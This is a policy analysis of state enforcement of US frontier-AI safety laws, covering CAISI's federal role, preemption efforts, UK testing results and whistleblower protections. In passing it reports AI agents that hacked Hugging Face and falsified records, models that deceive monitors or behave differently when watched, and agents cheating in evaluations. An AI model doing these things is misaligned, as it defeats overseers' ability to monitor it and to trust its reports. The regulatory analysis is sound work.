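The center concentrates on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These examples overlap with the catastrophic risks in the state laws, but they don't include loss of control, which caused most of the trouble over OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

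CAISI has little legal protection because no statute sets out its duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* warns that more money alone might not give the center the authority to carry out those duties. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes that bill or a similar one, the administration can reshape the center as it likes.

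### What changed in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This category differs from the one in state law, which defines frontier models by computing power.

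The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It doesn't mention CAISI by name, and it gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible. He argued in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that open findings help other researchers and that the NSA and CAISI could work together.

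ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, so the pause was not total. The administration may have been more willing to publish findings about Chinese models than about American ones. If so, the exception does little to help California, Illinois or New York, whose most likely defendants are American.

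Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection might bring CAISI more prominence and money. Johnson had said the White House was elevating CAISI's work on deciding which models represent a step change in capability. The federal government has kept its evaluators but made it harder for anyone else to use them.

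In late September the administration issued another executive order and reached an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the Associated Press found that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report should be ready in early 2027.

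### Federal rules in place of state reports

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow in place of California's incident reporting requirements. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use it notifies Cal OES. The RAISE Act also allows New York to accept federal rules or guidance, and Illinois can recognize federal equivalents for audits as well as reports.

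These clauses spare companies duplicate paperwork, but they don't give the state any expertise and could leave it with less information. SB 53 doesn't require the federal standard to include reports to California, so a developer could satisfy the law by reporting an incident to a federal agency and not to Cal OES.

In return, California could penalize developers that opt into a federal standard and then fail to meet it. That failure violates SB 53 even if the standard is voluntary guidance that the federal government can't enforce. But the attorney general would have to prove the failure, and a federal office might hold the best evidence and be unwilling to share it.

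The June order can't serve as a substitute because it doesn't require incident reporting. A voluntary accord would also be a poor substitute unless its reporting requirements were as strict as California's.

### Asking for help or for records

SB 53 also permits Cal OES to pass incident reports to the federal government. An official who receives a report about a model that deceived its monitors could send it to CAISI and ask how serious the incident looks. In an emergency, this may be the quickest way to reach somebody who has tested similar models. It works only if CAISI chooses to answer. Cal OES also may not be free to share the confidential summaries of internal use in the same way.

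The center's public description gives no sign that it expects calls from state regulators. NIST lists the defense, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies among its partners, but no states. The June order allows agencies to share their assessments of models with "AI developers and researchers", but it includes state and local authorities only as possible recipients of cybersecurity tools and services.

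A state could try to compel federal evaluators to share their findings, but it would probably lose. Federal agencies have rules that let them decide whether their employees may testify or produce records in other people's lawsuits, and the Supreme Court upheld such a rule in *United States ex rel. Touhy v. Ragen* (1951). A state court generally can't overrule a refusal, so the state's attorney general would have to challenge it separately in federal court. The attorney general could also request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts classified material and confidential business information, which together would cover most of a report on an unreleased model.

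Security clearances wouldn't solve the problem. Some state emergency officials hold them, and the federal government could brief those officials on a classified result. A briefing might help Cal OES decide whether to warn hospitals or power companies, but the attorney general couldn't show the result to a jury.

He would do better to ask the developer. CAISI gives companies feedback on their models, and a confidentiality clause in a private contract doesn't normally defeat a subpoena. OpenAI voluntarily published a little of this feedback in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company chooses what goes into a system card, and the full feedback might contain warnings that it left out. He could subpoena all of it. The company might then reply that the government had classified the material, or that federal officials must approve its release.

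CAISI's published methods are easier to obtain and may be more useful in the long run. The center develops guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems, and its research blog includes a post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. A state official who had read that post could ask a developer how it checked for cheating before reporting a reassuring score. The official could do this without any federal test results, but would need enough technical knowledge to judge the answer.

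### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is also supposed to identify state AI laws for the federal government to challenge. Trump gave it that task in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on December 11, 2025. The order directs the department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge laws it considers unlawful. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband funding.

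An executive order can't cancel a state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating the task force does not by itself change anyone's legal duties, because any effect depends on later steps, beginning with a referral from the Commerce Department. Congress could override state laws directly, but it had twice rejected a moratorium on them before Trump signed the order, according to Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

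The Institute for Law & AI expects the task force to argue that some state laws conflict with existing federal regulations and that others violate the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional principle that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it too heavily. The commerce clause argument would not be easy to win against SB 53, which applies to Californian and out-of-state developers alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though nearly all the pork it affected came from other states.

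The administration has also been slow. The list of onerous laws was due on March 11, 2026, and the department had not published it by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission missed the same deadline to issue guidance on when consumer law might override state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs". That argument for overriding state laws barely applies to SB 53, which regulates what developers disclose, not what their models output.

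The federal government's first move in court was against a different kind of law, Colorado's law on AI bias, which was the only state law that the December order singled out. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against it, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. A federal magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. But Colorado had joined the motion to suspend the case's deadlines because its legislators might replace or amend the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Other states can therefore learn little from the pause about how a contested case would end. No federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act had come to light by early December 2026.

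The RAISE Act has opponents in Washington. Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy argued in a letter that it made New York a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reported. Two draft bills in Congress would affect the act more than any letter or lawsuit.

| Federal action | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Has agencies list "onerous" state laws, challenge them and withhold some funding | In force; the list was six weeks late on April 24, 2026 |
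| Colorado lawsuit | Challenges a state law on AI bias | A judge paused enforcement in spring 2026, with no ruling on the law itself |
| House draft, June 2026 | Bars states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Discussion draft |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Creates a duty of care, lets Washington block unsafe models and overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation when reported |

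The House draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, so it would replace some of the state requirements it removed. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the draft, which would put existing federal programs into law. Obernolte also sponsors the bill to put CAISI into law. If both proposals passed, CAISI would become permanent, but states would lose the laws for which they would most want its evaluators.

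A ban on laws "targeting the development of AI models" would probably cover SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. It is less likely to cover California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law apply to every kind of business. OpenAI would surely argue that the state was using these laws to regulate model development, and the strength of that argument would depend on the ban's final wording.

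### The case for federal primacy

To judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which facts are already easy to find, and much of that knowledge is classified. The NSA also knows more about foreign hackers' methods than any state agency does. Even if California hired excellent model evaluators, they couldn't read classified files without federal permission.

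Skilled people are also scarce. If three states, and later perhaps ten, each built a laboratory, they would compete for the same few hundred candidates and run many of the same tests. OpenAI, which published a federal policy blueprint in June 2026, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A developer has an interest in dealing with one friendly evaluator instead of several suspicious ones, but the request could still be right. A properly funded outside laboratory would be better for everyone than one that costs less than a single large audit contract in some other industries.

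A patchwork of state rules is less of a problem for frontier AI than in most fields because California, New York and Illinois wrote their laws from nearly the same template. A company that reports ordinary incidents within 72 hours and emergencies within 24 hours will meet the deadlines in all three states. Illinois's yearly audit is an extra burden, though a developer can show the same audit to anyone who asks.

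The more serious difficulty is that federal evaluators have the expertise but no power to enforce safety rules. The June order rules out mandatory approval, the testing agreements are voluntary, and the September accord relies on companies to police themselves. If Congress cancelled the state laws and added nothing, the people who understand the models would have no rule to enforce. The Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would change this by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and giving the federal government the power to stop a release. A federal law with those two provisions, and evaluators to support them, would be stronger than anything the three states have passed, and the states would have a much harder time defending their own laws.

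### Why states want to keep their powers

That law doesn't exist, and states have reason to doubt that it will pass soon. The House draft would require them to stop enforcing their own laws for three years.

CAISI's recent history is an even stronger reason for states not to depend on it. Within one year it lost two directors, changed its name, stopped most of its publishing and began to answer informally to the White House. If California had relied on CAISI's public reports as its main evidence about new models, it would have lost most of that evidence in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, because of a decision in which no Californian official had a say. A friendlier administration may take office, but a state can't plan its enforcement around support that the next one could withdraw.

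Federal testing and state enforcement are not incompatible. Since 2009, state attorneys general have had the power to enforce HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records, and the federal health department has trained their staff to do it. Congress could arrange AI in a similar way, with CAISI testing models and sending the results, under rules on secrecy, to whichever attorney general was investigating. This would suit the skills of both sides. It would also require Washington to want states to win some of their cases, and at present it is trying to stop them from having such laws at all. (The FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organizations would be another federal source of expertise, if Congress ever passes it.)

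### Results from the UK

The UK government's AI Security Institute has roughly eight times CAISI's budget and is outside the White House's control. It also publishes some of its results. In late 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, then released reports on both. Regulators in California and New York can read such reports for free.

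A state could reasonably use British findings to decide which models to examine. If the institute reported that a new model was far better at hacking than its developer had suggested, an attorney general would have a good reason to open an investigation and a list of questions to ask. An expert witness could also learn from the institute's methods.

The findings would be less dependable as trial evidence. The institute chooses which results to publish and when, and no American court can simply order British civil servants to come and defend them. OpenAI's lawyers would object that the report was hearsay, a statement made outside court that the other side can't cross-examine. Courts allow exceptions for some official records, but a judge might not extend one to a foreign agency's opinion about a model. The British testers might also have examined an earlier version than the one on sale. They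 depend on developers for early access, so they have reasons to avoid becoming regular witnesses for American prosecutors.

### A test result is not a broken promise

Even a cooperative federal laboratory would answer only some of a state's questions. CAISI can find out what a model can do, but to show that a company broke its promise, the state has to prove what the company promised, what it did, and often what it knew.

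California's lawsuit depends mainly on that second kind of proof. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The models hacked Hugging Face, so a federal test isn't needed to show that they could hack. CAISI could test them for a month and still not learn whether OpenAI had carried out the monitoring it described, or who decided on June 27 to let the evaluation continue.

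| What a state might have to show | What a CAISI test could add |
|---|---|
| A developer left a required subject out of its framework | Nothing |
| A developer skipped monitoring that it had promised | Very little |
| A model had reached the level at which promised safeguards apply | A great deal, if the framework defines the level clearly |
| A developer described a model's risks too favorably | Useful evidence, together with the developer's own records |
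| An incident materially increased catastrophic risk | Some help, mostly through an expert who can explain the results |

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the third row. CAISI had examined that model, but OpenAI had set no threshold for long-range autonomy, so even with a detailed federal report, a court would have had to decide how much autonomy was enough.

The version that CAISI tests also matters. A model without its safeguards may give dangerous instructions that the public version refuses to give. Such a result is good evidence that the developer needed strong safeguards, but not that the safeguards failed. To prove that they failed, the state would need tests of the released version or records of what users got out of it.

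A federal test result would be most valuable to a state as evidence of what the developer knew. Suppose CAISI warned a company in March that its model could plan a serious attack on a power grid, and in April the company released the model and told the public that its tests had found no such ability. The attorney general would have to prove that the company received the warning and then made a statement it couldn't reasonably believe, but not that CAISI was right. A dated email could be enough to prove this. He could demand it from the company without going through the federal government, but someone would first have to tell him it existed.

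## Whistleblowers as a source of evidence

Insiders at an AI company know things that a federal laboratory or an outside auditor can't easily find out, such as which test the company skipped, who agreed to skip it and where the record is. In September 2026 the Midas Project could see that risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's system cards, as Forlini reported, but it couldn't see whether OpenAI had assessed the models for loss of control. Someone on OpenAI's safety staff could probably have answered that easily.

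A tip can also expose a rare violation that an auditor checking only a sample of records would probably miss. An employee who took part in a questionable decision can say which file to ask for, and the attorney general can name it in a subpoena.

### What a tip leaves to the state

A state regulator who receives a tip still has to determine whether it describes a violation. If an employee reports that the company promised to test every new model for biological risk but released the latest one untested, a lawyer can check the promise in the company's safety framework and demand the test log. If the employee instead reports that the company ran the test but gave the model too little time to do well, an expert has to decide how much time a fair test allows, and the framework may not address that question.

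The most worrying tip may not describe a violation. For example, an employee might report that a model behaves differently when it seems to detect monitoring, even though the company has kept every promise in its framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. It adds that his office and Cal OES both need access to specialists who can evaluate reports of catastrophic risk.

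An employee who reports a problem can explain some of it, which makes a tip easier to assess than a redacted audit report. But the employee may have seen only part of the project, or may be continuing an argument they lost at work. An official with no technical knowledge would struggle to tell a sound warning from a mistaken one, and an anonymous employee may not answer follow-up questions.

### What SB 53 protects

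SB 53's whistleblower rules are in California's Labor Code and apply to every frontier developer, not only the large ones. A developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or use a contract or policy to prevent such a disclosure. The California Legislature defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

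A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53. They may also report that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the developer has broken no law. In either case, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the claim, but the claim doesn't have to be correct.

That standard would have mattered after the attack on Hugging Face. Cal OES concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, although there was a reasonable argument that the agents' falsified records met the law's definition of deception. If a covered employee had found those records and told the attorney general that OpenAI had missed the reporting deadline, the law would probably have protected the employee even if a court later agreed with Cal OES.

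The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES is not on this list, which is odd because it receives the companies' own incident reports. LawAI notes that employees can still report lawbreaking to Cal OES under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to a journalist, even in an emergency.

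SB 53's whistleblower rules are broader than the rest of the law in that they cover danger from any foundation model a frontier developer makes, including one trained with less than 10^26 operations. An employee could therefore warn the attorney general about a small but dangerous model even though the company would not have to report incidents involving it to the state.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously, and employees need only act in good faith to use it. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. These quarterly disclosures would give an attorney general dated evidence of what the company's leaders knew.

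This channel carries risks for employees, however. SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their report, a higher standard than good faith. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion may have no claim under the law if the company identifies and fires them. LawAI thinks companies will often be able to identify who wrote a report, especially if few people can use the channel, and notes that nothing explicitly forbids them from trying.

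An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and SB 53 makes such a case easier to win than an ordinary employment dispute. The employee has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstatement, and must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The judge can also make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

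The money at stake is less clear. Tech Policy Press's *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* objects that SB 53 doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages and sets no time limit for suing, so the parties will have to litigate those questions too. SB 53 does preserve any remedies that other state laws offer. The government's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to LawAI, or one percent of the maximum for breaking a promise in a safety framework.

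Starting on January 1, 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized yearly summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The summary doesn't have to include tips that other employees send under the general whistleblower law, so it may understate how much insiders are telling the state.

### Four people with something to report

How well the law protects an insider depends on their job and on where they work.

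| Person | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Can report violations and catastrophic dangers | Can report violations and any substantial, specific danger to public health or safety | Same as New York |
| Engineer outside the safety team | Can report violations only | Same as the researcher | Same as the researcher |
| Contractor | Probably unprotected, unless a court treats the person as an employee | Protected as an individual | Protected unless truly independent |
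| Former employee | Unclear, since SB 53 doesn't mention them | Expressly protected | Protected at least against interference with a later job |

California's whistleblower protections clearly cover the safety researcher, but whether they cover the engineer depends on how courts read "responsible for". LawAI argues that the phrase could include anyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents even if they damage only property. A narrower reading would include only the staff who handle catastrophic risk.

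If one of the on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue in June 2026 had disagreed and called the attorney general, a court would first have had to decide whether responding to alerts made that person responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If it did, the employee could have reported a catastrophic danger. If it didn't, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking a law, for example by omitting monitoring that its framework promised. Most engineers don't know their employer's framework well enough to make that judgment during a shift.

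SB 53's lack of protection for contractors is a more serious gap because, as LawAI notes, frontier companies often hire them to test models for safety. A contractor who spends months trying to make a model misbehave may know more about its dangers than most of the permanent staff. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are really employees, but few people would risk their career on that argument. SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluation firms from retaliation either.

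Former employees can often speak more freely, but they may have a lot to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now forbids developers to enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from going to the attorney general. But it doesn't specifically address agreements that let a company take back equity, and it might not have protected the kind of public criticism that OpenAI's agreement restricted.

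### What Illinois and New York add

Illinois copied most of California's rules for covered employees, but not those on proof and temporary relief. It also added the state's emergency-management agency to the list of recipients for employees' reports. The Illinois AI act itself sets no penalty for retaliation and rules out private lawsuits, so an employee would have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act.

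The older act is broader. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, which revised it from 2025, lets any employee tell a government agency about a practice that they believe in good faith to be unlawful or to pose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people. A contractor counts as an employee unless they are free from the company's control, work outside its usual business or premises, and have an independent trade. An employee who wins a retaliation case can get their job back, with back pay and up to $20,000 in additional payments. The attorney general can also investigate retaliation and sue over it.

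The AI act adds a sentence to this law that protects employees who disclose "in good faith any violation" of the AI act. Most of the provisions before it specify who must receive the disclosure, but this sentence doesn't. An employee could argue that it protects a disclosure to a newspaper. That would be the widest protection in any of the three states, though a court might decide that legislators didn't intend it. They were careless elsewhere in the act, where the clause meant to keep covered employees' reports out of public records requests refers to section 30 instead of section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules.

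New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, but the New York State Senate's text of the act leaves rights under other laws intact. The relevant law is section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which FindLaw reproduces. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of unlawful conduct or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A court can award lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the retaliation was willful or malicious, punitive damages.

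The New York law also has drawbacks. Before going to the government, an employee must normally tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger, and a reasonable belief that the company would destroy evidence. The law lacks California's demanding standard of proof for employers, and it lets a judge order an employee to pay the company's legal fees if the employee's lawsuit had no basis in law or fact.

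An employee can't simply choose the state with the strongest protections. LawAI notes that California's whistleblower law covers people employed under California law, while Illinois's act applies to employers with at least one employee in Illinois. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the state with the narrowest protections, California, probably has the most people with something to report.

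### The amendments of September 2025

The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, reported that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025, shortly before the bill passed, narrowed the protection to "covered employees". The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, and the advocacy group Oakland Privacy had backed an early draft, and both regretted the change.

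A covered employee can report a broken promise in a safety framework before anyone is hurt. The Public Press overstates the law's limits when it reports that, apart from predicted catastrophes, employees are protected only if a safety problem has already led to injury or death. Most incidents on the list of critical safety incidents do require harm, but the list helps to determine who is covered and doesn't limit what they can report.

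An employee who reports a danger rather than a violation must have reasonable cause to expect a disaster large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy says that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". That overstates the proof required, but she has a point that the scale of a disaster is hard to predict. LawAI fears that a threshold so hard to calculate will discourage people from reporting, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify.

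Senator Wiener, the bill's author, told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments. He defended the result as "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that are dangerous but may be legal. The Public Press answered that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads have protected such reports for years, including those made by contractors.

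Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended excluding contractors by saying that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly against companies, and that developers were worried about their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets doesn't justify the exclusion, because SB 53 protects reports to officials, not to the public. It also exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Legislators could have treated contractors' reports the same way. The risk of unfair use is real, but the law already denies protection to baseless claims by requiring reasonable cause.

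### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees are a valuable source of evidence. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced who first exposed 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases exposed by someone other than the company's own management, employees were responsible for 17 percent, auditors for about 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, for 7 percent.

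The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found a larger role for insiders in 2024, when it surveyed its members about 1,921 cases they had investigated around the world. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, while external audits exposed 3 percent. About half of the tips came from employees. The members chose which cases to describe, so the sample may not be typical, and both studies leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

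Insiders may expose a smaller share of AI safety violations than of accounting fraud. An accountant who sees a false invoice usually knows that it is false, but an engineer at a frontier developer may see a worrying test result and not know whether it breaks any rule. However, auditors of frontier models have far less experience than auditors of accounts, which gives employees a larger advantage over them in detecting violations.

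Internal reporting channels may help as well. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed more than a million internal reports at American public companies and found that companies whose employees used these channels more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less to settle them. Better-run companies may encourage more reports, so the channels may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result is a reason not to treat many internal reports at a developer as a bad sign.

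### The missing rewards

None of the three AI laws pays whistleblowers for information, though payment seemed to matter a great deal in Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. In health care, where the government is a major customer and such rewards are often available, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. In the same study, 82 percent of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

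The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Nobody knows how many of them would have come forward without the money, but they gave the SEC a lot of useful information that it might otherwise never have received.

The same formula would pay little under SB 53. A single violation can't cost a developer more than $1 million, so it would fall just short of the SEC's minimum. If California waived that minimum and paid the highest rate, the reward would be:

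0.30 × $1,000,000 = $300,000

Kokotajlo risked about $2 million, more than six times a 30 percent reward from one maximum penalty. A developer would have to pay seven maximum penalties before the reward exceeded what he risked. A share of the penalties under California's Unfair Competition Law could be far larger, because that law doesn't limit the total. If the state won $100 million, the whistleblower would receive between $10 million and $30 million.

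An award set as a percentage of the penalty also gives nothing to an employee who reports a serious danger when no law has been broken, because the state collects no penalty. Legislators could offer fixed payments for such reports. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws once the laws take effect in January 2027, and could include the payments in those charges.

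However, rewards would bring more work. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, more than 14,000 of them from just two people. A state would attract far fewer, but it would still need staff who could quickly discard the bad ones, and it lacks such staff. Whistleblowers also have motives other than money. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Such people may care more about a secure job and a clear right to speak than about a reward.

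Without state rewards, some tips may go to federal agencies instead. If a developer misled investors about its safety practices, an employee could report it to the SEC and might receive a reward. Such reports will become more likely if OpenAI goes public. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a federal authority, but it doesn't require that authority to inform California.

### Tips to the states so far

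By early December 2026, no tip to a state from a frontier developer's employee had become public. Most of the published evidence in California's lawsuit came from OpenAI. The lack of public tips is weak evidence that none were made, because California keeps covered employees' reports confidential and a sensible whistleblower would want it to. The attorney general's first yearly summary may show whether he has received any.

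Employees have reasons to hesitate before reporting concerns. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and they want Congress to pass stronger federal protections. California wrote its rules on proof to address this difficulty, but a concern about children using a product would seldom qualify as a catastrophic risk. An employee who raised one would therefore probably have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking a law.

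In September, New York's attorney general urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Section 740 already protects such reports, even though the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January. But an employee who uses the portal without first telling a supervisor could lose that protection if the company discovers who sent the tip, unless one of Section 740's exceptions applies.

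## Technical staff inside state government

An employee's tip, an auditor's report or a federal test result is useful to a state only if an official can tell whether it matters. By the end of 2026, California had at least some staff who could do this, though New York and Illinois had announced much less. The case for doubting that states can enforce their AI laws rests on the assumption that they have no such staff.

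### What California has asked for

The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists Governor Newsom's requests for carrying out SB 53 in the budget year that began in July 2026. Cal OES would get two positions and $618,000 a year. The Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, would get eight positions and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years. In March the subcommittee postponed its decision on both requests, so the final amounts may differ.

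Two people is very few for an agency with 1,914 positions. The request describes their job as setting up the channels through which developers and the public submit reports, and it doesn't mention analyzing those reports. The administration told the committee that late amendments had kept Cal OES's costs out of the estimates legislators saw while considering the bill.

The Justice Department's request is more generous, but the agenda doesn't specify how many of the eight would be lawyers. In the same document, the department requested two deputy attorneys general, a legal secretary and money for outside consultants, at $1.1 million a year, to fight illegal online gambling. It expected this team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, with the help of software consultants and expert witnesses. At that rate, eight people could handle roughly three to five cases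 at a time, although the lawsuit against OpenAI could easily occupy most of those staff.

The department has less money in reserve for experts than it used to. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go into a fund that the attorney general can spend on consumer cases. The state borrowed $280 million from this fund over two years, and the committee expected the fund's balance to fall from $216 million in mid-2025 to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28, which may be too late for the OpenAI case.

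### Advisers from outside the civil service

California is also bringing in specialists through a nonprofit. The California Council on Science and Technology's *AI Science Advisor to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2026), posted in April, advertised a full-time position inside Cal OES for at least a year. The council, which the legislature established, would employ the adviser and pay $190,000 to $220,000, or more for an exceptional candidate. It preferred someone with a doctorate or equivalent experience, a background in AI safety incidents and risk assessment, and experience training and deploying frontier models. Someone with those qualifications could judge a developer's evaluations and probably run some.

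The council advertised a similar post in *AI Science Advisor to the California Department of Technology* (2026). That department has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, so it needs someone who understands how developers measure computing power. According to the council's *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)*, the program will also place senior AI fellows in both agencies.

At least one specialist now works for the state. Ziosi and colleagues note in their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 that co-writer Michael Chen, who worked on it at the University of Oxford, is now at Cal OES, but they don't give his job title. They also note two moves to AI companies, which are strong competitors for such staff. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another co-writer, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI.

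Cal OES may also gain more cybersecurity expertise. In August the Governor of California (2026) announced a program to help the agency and its partners detect and respond to cyberattacks. The program is meant to defend public services and infrastructure, but people who investigate intrusions could also investigate one by an AI agent.

### New York and Illinois

New York has created an office but has said little about who will work there. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* called the office "as-yet-unnamed".

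| Agency | Staff or money made public by early December 2026 | Work due |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Two positions and $618,000 requested; a science adviser's post advertised; at least one AI policy researcher at the agency | Already receives reports; first yearly summary due from January 1, 2027 |
| California Department of Justice | Eight positions and $2.2 million requested | Lawsuit against OpenAI under way |
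| California Department of Technology | A science adviser's post advertised | First review of definitions due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York's DFS office | No budget, job posting or named director found | Receives reports from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | No budget or job posting for this work found | Receives reports from January 1, 2027; audits come later |

Neither New York nor Illinois appeared to have proposed rules or forms for developers either. Both states may be further along than this suggests, since agencies often reassign existing staff without announcing it. But within weeks, New York's DFS office will start receiving incident reports, which have a 72-hour filing deadline.

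### How developers pay for oversight

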